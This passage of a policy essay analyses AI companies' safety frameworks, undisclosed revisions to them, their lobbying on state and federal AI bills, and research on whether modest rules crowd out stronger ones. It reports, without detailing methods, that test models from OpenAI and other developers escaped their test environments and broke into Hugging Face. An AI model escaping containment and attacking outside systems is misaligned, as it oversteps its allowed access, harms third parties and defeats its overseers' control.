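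The critics were right that the promises were weak. A company that can rewrite its own pledge is not bound by it, and Campos and others had expected competition to lead to a rewrite. The critics were also largely right about the law. Hubinger expected governments to turn the promises into compulsory limits, but SB 53 and its successors required the published document and left out the duty to stop.

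Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with making its models considerably harder to "jailbreak", or trick into helping with dangerous requests such as those about biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate on that work, and he doubts they would have done so without a stated goal. His position gives him a reason to say this, but the claim is specific, and under the test above such a change counts against calling the policy mere safety-washing.

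The developments since 2023 do not settle whether scaling policies also displaced something better. Karnofsky says he has seen almost no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs. If so, the policies had little to displace. A commenter replied that Amodei had helped create that climate by dismissing a pause in his earlier writing. Both could be partly right, and nobody can observe what politicians would have wanted if the policies had never existed.

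### Changes that companies did not announce

Anthropic at least explained why it dropped its pledge. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, examined how often developers tell readers about changes to their frameworks. Zhu collected all 43 public versions that could be found from the twelve developers, along with the companies' changelogs and announcements. Zhu also traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers, recording whether each commitment became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. A change counted as material if it altered, for instance, who was responsible, what triggered the commitment, or how firmly it bound the company.

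Zhu checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision. Under a strict standard, a change was "silent" unless the account identified both the commitment and the direction of the change. Under a lenient standard, it was silent only if the account didn't mention even the general type of commitment.

| What Zhu measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Material changes in the eight revisions that came with an account | 392 |
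| Silent on the strict standard | 64% |
| Silent on the lenient standard | 30% |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 75% |
| Weakened, removed or relocated commitments that were silent (strict) | 70% |
| Strengthened commitments that were silent (strict) | 52% |

Google DeepMind, for example, had a danger threshold for models that sped up AI research to about twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. A later version refers only to "historical rates", with no multiple, though the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI made the other four revisions and gave no account of them.

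Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but it did not do so for version 3.0. Zhu counted 58 of that version's 86 material changes as undisclosed by a strict standard, and 27 by a lenient one. For instance, Anthropic's account of the changes never mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

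The 75 percent figure makes the changes look worse than they were because it leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. Weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up just under half of all material changes when those additions are counted. The classification also depends on judgement. Anthropic's Claude models did much of it, including for Anthropic's own policy, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person classified the changes independently. Two other Claude models that reclassified a sample often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or partly, but agreed much more closely that most changes were weakenings.

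Zhu does not accuse the companies of concealment, since changelog writers may simply describe the changes they care about most. But the results matter for the third question in the test, because an outsider who reads only a company's account of its revisions will usually miss the details, especially the bad news.

### What a statute adds

A company that says it complies with SB 53 makes a narrower claim than one that says it scales responsibly, and its claim may well be true. If it is false, the state can seek a fine, whereas a company that broke a voluntary promise risked only embarrassment.

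Outsiders also have better ways to find out whether a developer follows its published framework. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A member of a testing team knows whether a test took place, which readers can't tell from the framework alone. The Illinois audits will add another check.

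Complying with a safety law is not in itself safety-washing under the three-part test. The company makes a true claim, has taken on duties it can be fined for breaching, and faces people who could expose it. Those duties address the complaint that companies can break their promises unnoticed, but three other complaints from 2023 still apply.

Campos's main objection applies to the statutes almost unchanged, because developers still choose their own limits. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less. It probably did not cause Anthropic's retreat from hard commitments, since Karnofsky had been arguing for that change for about a year, starting well before the bill passed. But Anthropic now keeps its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so its voluntary policy can be more ambitious without adding to what a court could enforce. The public may not notice which document contains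 a given promise.

The statutes also do little to stop a company from weakening its promises, since it only has to publish the change and justify it. Even if Anthropic's pause pledge had been in its compliance document, an explanation like the one it gave in February would have satisfied SB 53. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily use to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for a changelog describing how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that companies can meet both duties with a general description, and proposes that they list each material change and its direction. The share of silent changes was 60 percent in the three revisions finished before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five finished afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but the share did not fall.

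Finally, readers may mistake a company's compliance with a statute for official approval of its models, whereas they can discount the company's own policy as they would an advertisement. American law forbids tobacco companies to suggest that the government has approved their products, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule. Campos's 2023 remedy would suit a statute better than it suited the voluntary policies. A legislature could require every published framework to state that the developer chose its own limits and that no public authority has found them sufficient.

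## Why do AI companies back some safety bills and fight others?

If people can mistake compliance with a modest law for official approval, AI companies have a reason to want such laws. They do take an interest in them. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But a company might also back a modest rule because it expects the rule to hurt its rivals more, prefers one national law to fifty state ones, or thinks the rule would help.

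### Anthropic's case for SB 53

AI developers split over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have let the attorney general challenge a dangerous release in court. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

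Anthropic supported SB 53 much more firmly. In its endorsement of 8 September 2025, the company said that it would rather have a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one (Anthropic 2025). It preferred the bill's disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had spoiled SB 1047.

Anthropic's main argument was that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If disclosure is compulsory, no developer can gain an advantage by keeping quiet. This argument is sound for disclosure, but it doesn't extend to testing, because a developer that stops testing early still gains an advantage.

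Anthropic also said the bill would formalize practices that it and many competitors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. This supports P1, because a law that requires what the leading companies already do can't slow them much. But it can stop them from doing less, which was the benefit Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge five months later suggests the pressure the company had described was real.

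When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules. A company that wanted only the least burdensome law had no need to ask for these things, but asking carried little risk because the bill was almost finished.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 but later asked the state to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California's law did not require OpenAI to disclose this. The following month, the company asked legislators to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers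 to monitor them for serious incidents.

OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This definition closely matches OpenAI's own accident. OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in and suffered the embarrassment, so the new duty would mostly affect future accidents, including its rivals'. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days.

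### A shield from liability in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill offered developers a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. According to Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, a frontier developer would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return it had to publish a safety plan, but the bill contained no way to enforce the plan. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported that the requirement did not apply in every case.

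Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 200 people, and the developer had skipped a test that most of its competitors run. Ordinarily the families could sue for negligence by arguing that a careful developer would have run the test. Under SB 3444 they would have had to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. If the same mistake had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, the ordinary rules would have applied, because the bill gave developers this protection only in larger disasters.

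Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind, so the bill set a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get almost total protection in exchange for meeting a weak requirement.

OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and set up a system for reporting incidents. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

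The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have written into law something like P2, the claim that people mistake compliance for responsibility. A published plan would have protected a careless company in court even if the judge, the jury and the public all thought it had behaved badly. Its victims would have been worse off than with no law, even if the plan had reassured nobody.

Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. In May the legislature passed SB 315, which requires yearly audits, and both companies had endorsed it before the vote, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). The audits were not hard to accept, since they mainly hold a developer to its own promises. OpenAI may have changed its mind about what Illinois needed, or it may have wanted good relations with the bill's sponsors when the House was about to pass it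 with no votes against.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", according to Quartz (2026). Its *Advanced AI Framework* proposed that independent evaluators examine the most capable models and that governments have some way to block dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) also said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal ones were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and that companies that complied should get no safe harbour from lawsuits.

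On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft was weaker than the framework on several points.

| Question | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
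|---|---|---|
| When may federal law override state law? | Only if it is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only narrowly | It overrides state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Who vouches for the evaluators? | Government standards, perhaps with licences, ratings and random assignment to developers | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
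| How can the government stop a model? | Several options, including direct orders by an agency, or a lawsuit with temporary orders in an emergency | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| How great must the danger be? | A significant risk of catastrophic harm that remains despite the safeguards | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
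| Can officials update the rules? | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may have wider powers to make rules | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

Under the draft, the developer could choose and pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model.

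Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explained why the department might lose in court. It would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

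The word "imminent" would make the case even harder. A model that could explain how to build a biological weapon may be dangerous for years before anyone uses it that way. By the time officials could prove that an attack was close, the attacker might already have the instructions.

The draft also barred every other federal agency from suspending a model, and barred states from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. State courts already have a general power to order a defendant to stop endangering the public, and Calvin concluded that the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. His objection is mostly to the override of state law, which critics sometimes confuse with the charge that modest regulation legitimizes the race. Without the override, state courts would keep their power, and the federal procedure would add another way to stop a model,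 even if a slow one.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, found the draft weaker than Anthropic's own framework. He also found it weaker than existing state laws on some points, such as reporting deadlines and models that companies use internally. He argued that by the test Anthropic had set in June, the draft should not have overridden any state law.

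Hashim's argument was closer to P3. He thought politicians were unusually willing to act after the summer's incidents, and that a weak law passed now could prevent a stronger one later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the bill would make people safer than having no regulation at any level of government. His view comes close to the charge that modest regulation legitimizes the race, though it concerns only one bill.

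Others were less critical of the draft. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered. He noted that it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did, a competing bipartisan bill in the House. Hashim praised its rules on security and on models that escape containment.

Bullock also saw a legitimate reason for the weak blocking power, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had grounds for this fear because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, CNA reported, and in June had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

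Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced at length on thezvi. Cimino said the company had shown the draft to a few congressional offices and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He added that the danger thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

He conceded most on state law, saying Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He said the bar for blocking should guard against abuse but not be so high that officials never use the power. The company was also working on ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators, and on how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry when the risks warranted it.

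Mowshowitz replied that some frontier risks are irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Cimino had compared the court procedure to emergency action against unsafe workplaces and chemicals, but Mowshowitz thought those dangers were too ordinary for the comparison to work. In his reply, Cimino repeated that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, but he didn't explain why he defended a draft that offered a weak one.

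### The wider record

OpenAI published its federal proposal eight days before Anthropic published its framework. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, critics observed that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depended on.

Trade groups have concentrated on state laws too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies in Washington, wants one national standard. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.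 CCIA also opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, and asked the governor to veto it because it would add to a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

According to a reporter quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 midterms and then withdrew $25 million. Mowshowitz describes it as money against regulation.

In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments that nobody can enforce in court. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

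| Date | Measure | What it would do | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | California, SB 1047 | Let the state ask a court whether a company should have released a model | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Anthropic hesitantly favourable after amendments |
| May 2025 | Federal ban on state AI laws | Stop states from regulating AI for ten years | Anthropic against |
| September 2025 | California, SB 53 | Require disclosure and incident reports | Anthropic for; OpenAI had opposed it |
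| 2025–2026 | New York, RAISE Act | Require much the same as SB 53 | Anthropic for; OpenAI says it worked with legislators on it |
| March–May 2026 | Connecticut, SB 5 | Regulate AI broadly | CCIA against |
| April 2026 | Illinois, SB 3444 | Shield developers from most lawsuits over mass casualties | OpenAI for; Anthropic against |
| April 2026 | Illinois, SB 3261 | Require safety plans and create liability for harm to children | Anthropic for |
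| May 2026 | Illinois, SB 315 | Add a yearly audit to disclosure | Anthropic and OpenAI for |
| August 2026 | Extension of SB 53 | Cover models still in training | OpenAI for |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Promise internal controls and an outside auditor | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft federal bill | Require evaluators, override some state laws | Anthropic for |

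### Do the companies want approval?

A company that wants public approval can be expected to support rules that make it look supervised without restricting it much, and to oppose rules that could stop a release. Its support should be strongest after an accident. Much of the table fits this pattern. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought the only state bill that could have brought a release before a judge, but all three signed an accord that nobody can enforce. OpenAI asked for a tougher SB 53 a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. Earlier, when defending its support for SB 3444, it told Munis it had worked with California lawmakers but didn't mention that it had opposed the result.

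Other positions are hard to explain as attempts to look responsible. Asking for protection from lawsuits over mass deaths looks very irresponsible. Anthropic's draft bill angered the safety advocates who had most often praised the company. In its framework, Anthropic also asked for governments to be able to block models, which is more than a company needs to ask for just to look responsible.

Even if companies back bills to win approval, they may not get what they want. OpenAI may hope that voters will forgive the break-in, but by asking for a stronger law, it also reminds legislators that the existing law missed the break-in.

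### Do they want to burden their rivals?

Some companies have favoured regulation because it hurts their competitors more. Philip Morris, for example, backed federal regulation of cigarettes that smaller tobacco companies opposed. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, suspect Anthropic of the same strategy. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups.

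Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting small companies, though Sacks's argument implies that it should want its preferred laws to cover them. Its own framework would lower the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, but would apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending test would cover a newcomer that had raised billions from investors but sold little, which the state laws mostly don't regulate, but most startups spend far less than that.

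Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is the one case in the table that clearly doesn't fit the theory. The bill would have protected every frontier developer, so a company eager to raise its rivals' costs had a reason to oppose it. But defeating the bill would also have denied Anthropic that protection, and as one of the largest developers, it would have been among the most likely to need it.

A narrower version of the theory is more plausible. Anthropic already published a framework and detailed reports on its models, so SB 53 required less change from it than from a frontier rival that published little. The law would put pressure on companies such as xAI, which revised its safety framework without explanation. But a company that sincerely wanted every developer to publish its safety work would support the same law. Anthropic's support for a law could distinguish the two motives only if the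 law hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, and none of the laws in the table clearly does.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made the opposite argument about small businesses, saying that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on them, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That may be true of broad laws such as Connecticut's, but the frontier laws place nearly all their duties on the largest developers.

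### Do they want a single law?

A company that mainly wants to avoid fifty different state laws should favour a federal rule and, until it gets one, support state laws that match one another and oppose those that don't. This explains the trade groups' positions well. Schruers even said that overriding the states was not an objective in itself and that the question was whether the country had a harmonized approach.

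Developers readily accepted New York's and Illinois's laws because both borrow most of California's wording. For a company already complying in California, a near copy in another state adds little work and makes any federal law more likely to resemble California's. OpenAI told Munis it hoped the state laws would inform a national framework.

Anthropic's early record points the other way. In May 2025 it lobbied Congress to vote against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have spared it every state rule. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the effort irritated White House officials, who came to see the company as an obstacle. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill overrides the same kind of state laws it had defended. As Anthropic would say, the later bill offered a federal standard in exchange and the earlier ban offered nothing, but its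 critics thought the standard too weak to justify overriding state laws.

OpenAI's August request also fits this explanation poorly. If California extended SB 53 to models in training and New York and Illinois did not make the same change, OpenAI would have to follow different rules in different states.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors began rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Companies that want uniform rules may now have to accept stronger ones to get them.

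### Do they believe in the rules?

A company that believes in a rule should support it consistently, even when doing so hurts the company. Anthropic has the best claim to having done this. It opposed the liability shield, defended the states' right to regulate it, and has backed the EU's code of practice and every state transparency law that reached a governor's desk. It has also argued that transparency alone is not enough, which would be an odd argument from a company that hoped disclosure would satisfy the public.

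Anthropic's sincerity does not make it a reliable judge of how strong a rule should be. It endorsed SB 53 with enthusiasm and SB 1047, which would have given the state more power over it, with doubts. Its stated reason for those doubts, that the science of evaluation was too young for detailed requirements, may have been right, but it was also convenient for the company. Sincere people with something to lose from a rule often find the arguments for a milder one more persuasive, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much that affected its judgement.

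OpenAI's changes of position could also be sincere. In July 2026 a model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, which until then had only been a prediction, and OpenAI had to explain it. The accident may have changed the company's view of what a law should cover.

The charge does not depend on which motive is correct, because a disclosure law that reassures voters does so whether or not the company's lobbyists believed in it. Companies' behaviour is better evidence for P1. Developers have accepted, with little resistance, disclosure rules and audits of whether they keep their own promises, but most opposed SB 1047, which could have affected when a model was released. Businesses usually know which rules will slow them down, but they can be wrong. A company that expects a strong law may also support a weak one to avoid it, even when the weak one is expensive.

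### Two positions that fit none of these

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's support of Illinois's SB 3444 is that OpenAI did not want victims to sue it. The bill offered a shield against such lawsuits in exchange for a safety plan, which would have required little of OpenAI because it already published a framework. Its support makes little sense as a bid for approval or a way to burden rivals. A desire for uniform state laws doesn't explain it either, since a shield that only Illinois offered would have made those laws less alike.

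Anthropic's draft bill contained a clause that would stop any federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. A wish for uniform state laws cannot explain the clause, because it restricts other parts of the federal government, and it doesn't raise rivals' costs either. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. This was understandable after the forced suspension in June.

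These two provisions would do harm without changing anyone's mind about AI. A family in Illinois would have lost its negligence claim, and a state court would have lost its power to stop a model, even if the public had come to trust the companies less. Legislators can fix these provisions more easily than misplaced trust, because they can delete the two clauses and pass the rest of the bill.

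## Does a modest rule reassure people and weaken support for stronger ones?

Legislators can delete a bad clause more easily than they can correct people's false belief that the law has made AI safe. Critics say that modest rules create this belief (P2) and that the belief weakens demand for real limits (P3). Researchers have tested very similar claims, but mostly about environmental policy and job discrimination.

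### How supporters describe the laws

Politicians who sponsor a modest law have reason to present it as a real protection that does not burden business. In September 2025, the week after California's legislature passed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *What They Are Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from researchers, executives and campaigners. Bruce Reed, head of AI at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it "a triumph for transparency and trust". He said Americans need to know and trust that AI is safe for the country to win the AI race.

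Reed therefore agrees with the harshest critics of modest rules that public trust helps the race, a claim close to P4, but he counts this in the law's favour. Other supporters made similar points. The chief executive of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, said that smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation. Wiener's office credited several California developers with "industry-leading safety practices" and said the bill would write companies' voluntary commitments into law.

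Some supporters sounded more alarmed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future and that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk there, expected the published information to help reveal threats in time. Anyone persuaded by Russell would probably want more regulation after SB 53 passed. The release shows what supporters hoped people would believe, but Wiener's office chose the quotations, and they don't show whether anyone felt reassured.

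The law also helps the companies' critics, who can now accuse a developer of breaking the law if it departs from its published framework.

### How judges came to trust compliance offices

Court rulings are a better test of P2 than press releases because judges have to decide real cases and explain their decisions. American employment law provides several decades of evidence.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination but did not explicitly require employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Many employers responded by writing antidiscrimination policies and creating equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These became widely accepted as signs of a lawful employer, although many did little to prevent discrimination. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argued in *When organizations rule* (2011) that judges gradually adopted the employers' idea of compliance.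 They use the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organizations a law regulates shape what the law means.

They tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how each opinion treated 45 kinds of policy, office and practice. A judge "deferred" to one of these structures by treating it as a sign of fair treatment without checking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In a 1984 case, for example, an appeals court faulted a dismissed worker for not using his employer's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In a later case, a company's harassment policy required a woman to complain first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing. The judge acknowledged the flaw but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the company.

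Deference became more common over time. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found it in 20 to 30 percent of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. They found none in appeals court opinions before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30 percent.

Each structure a judge deferred to was also associated with about two-thirds lower odds that the employee would win anything, after the researchers controlled for other features of the case. An employee with an otherwise even chance would have had about a one-in-four chance. Deference was nearly as bad for employees as a judge examining the structure and finding it adequate. Employees were far more likely to win at least part of their case when judges examined a structure and found it inadequate.

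The judges may have decided on other grounds and then cited the company's policies to justify their decisions. Krieger and colleagues admit that written opinions can't rule this out, but two of their results count against it. Deference had the largest effect among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favourable to employees and so had less reason to want an excuse. The pattern also held in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case before trial, when judges may not draw inferences against the employee.

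This is strong evidence that trained professionals can mistake the existence of a safeguard for proof that it works. In a lawsuit over a disaster involving a frontier model, a judge might treat the developer's published framework as a sign of care, even though the developer set its own limits. Illinois's SB 3444 would have made a published plan a legal defence, but judges in discrimination cases gave employers' policies similar weight though no statute required it.

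Judges might defer less in AI cases. Edelman and colleagues found that deference was most likely when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. In an AI case, expert witnesses can tell the court which tests a careful developer would have run, so the judge has less to guess. The employment cases also concern enforcement of an existing law, and don't show whether voters or legislators lost interest in a stronger one.

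### Does a weak measure reduce support for a strong one?

Researchers call it crowding out when a weak measure reduces support for a strong one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested for this effect in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They studied voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to limit the harm they do. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government regulation. In a 2019 article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra explained the companies' reasoning, which is that they can persuade people that costly regulation is unnecessary by signalling that they are dealing with a problem themselves.

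The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. This should worry supporters of modest AI laws, because a statute covers every large developer. Voters can easily see that a voluntary programme leaves out the worst company, but SB 53 covers that company too.

Another set of experiments, published in 2019, compared a weak government policy with a strong one. The weak policy was a "nudge", which changes people's default choice without forbidding any alternative. In this case, households would be put on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton. In the first experiments, some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, all participants answered questions about both policies, but the order varied. The researchers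 also tested a second pair, a nudge to save for retirement and an expansion of the social security tax. About 4,400 people took part in the six experiments.

| Strong policy and participants | Support without the nudge, or before considering it | Support with the nudge available, or after considering it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% | Yes |
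| Carbon tax, repeat | 72% | 63% | No |
| Carbon tax, described as costly | 46% | 38% | No |
| Carbon tax, described as costly, second test | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, paired with the retirement nudge | 44% | 44% | No |
| Carbon tax, varying the order | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Social security tax, varying the order | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Social security tax, public policy graduates | 64% | 54% | No |
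| Carbon tax, final experiment | 70% | 60% | No |

Participants could support both the nudge and the tax, so those who dropped the tax chose to. The unrelated retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, which suggests they weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. People who considered the tax first were just as willing to accept the nudge, so the effect ran in only one direction.

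The results for public policy graduates matter most for P3, which depends on legislators and officials as well as voters. More than half of these graduates had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. The graduates' support for the carbon tax still fell by 17 points when they considered the nudge first, about as much as in the general sample.

In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants how little the nudge would reduce emissions. Support for the tax then rose from 60 to 72 percent, about the same as among people who had considered the tax first. The information did not significantly reduce support for the nudge, which most people still wanted.

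Accurate information restored support for the stronger policy, so this looks more like what Carol and Jordan Steiker called legitimation than entrenchment. If AI laws work the same way, sponsors could prevent much of the harm by saying plainly how little a law requires, though those seeking votes and praise have little reason to.

### Studies that found no effect or the opposite

Other climate policy researchers have studied whether people who do something green themselves become less interested in government action. In 2017 the political scientist Seth Werfel found that household energy-saving reduced support for climate policy when people felt they had made enough progress. Other researchers have found that individual action increased support for government policy, according to a summary on climatechange.ie, *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly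 policy*.

*Crowding out*, from Landcare Research, reports on a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, which reduced their support for climate policy in farming. The message was less likely to reduce support for policies that protected wildlife.

*Moderating spillover* found, more reassuringly, that reflecting on one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that the researchers had described the policy as costing individuals rather than industry. A limit on AI training would cost companies first, so voters might have less reason to prefer a milder alternative. However, opponents of a limit would probably say that slower growth or losing the lead over China would hurt everyone.

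The carbon tax experiments give mixed evidence on whether cost matters. Describing the tax as more burdensome did not make crowding out worse, but explaining that the revenue could reduce other taxes restored support for the tax.

Company action can also increase support for legislation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* sets out two opposing predictions. When companies announce that they have changed their practices, people may think the problem is under control, or they may notice for the first time that it needs a law. In two studies, it found that such announcements could increase support, with effects that differed by political orientation.

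This seems to contradict Malhotra and colleagues, but the findings may both be right because the two projects asked about different laws. The announcements increased support for laws requiring practices that companies had already adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than what companies were doing. People may want every company to follow the practices of the better ones without wanting to go further. The state AI laws fit this pattern, since they made the companies' voluntary frameworks compulsory and added little else.

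How supporters present a small step may also affect support for larger ones. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviewed the evidence and recommended framing green behaviour as a step towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. Some supporters of SB 53 framed it this way, welcoming the law but adding that more work remained. A sponsor who presents the same law as a triumph gives people less reason to expect further laws.

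### What people want from AI regulation

Surveys on AI test P3 less directly than the climate experiments, but they concern the right technology. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed participants pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and asked them to choose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and was either national or international.

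Participants chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. In all seven countries, a clear majority favoured regulating AI. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China, people preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies.

The survey also found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, which is some evidence against the idea that trust reduces interest in rules. But participants were asked only whether AI "requires regulation", so the result doesn't show how many people want a licensing system. Someone fully satisfied with SB 53 could also agree that AI requires regulation.

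Another finding fits the critics' theory better. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, more strongly preferred safety to innovation. If a modest law makes AI seem less risky, it could weaken that preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where public support for regulation has responded strongly to perceived risks and prominent events. An accident might therefore undo any reassurance a law had given.

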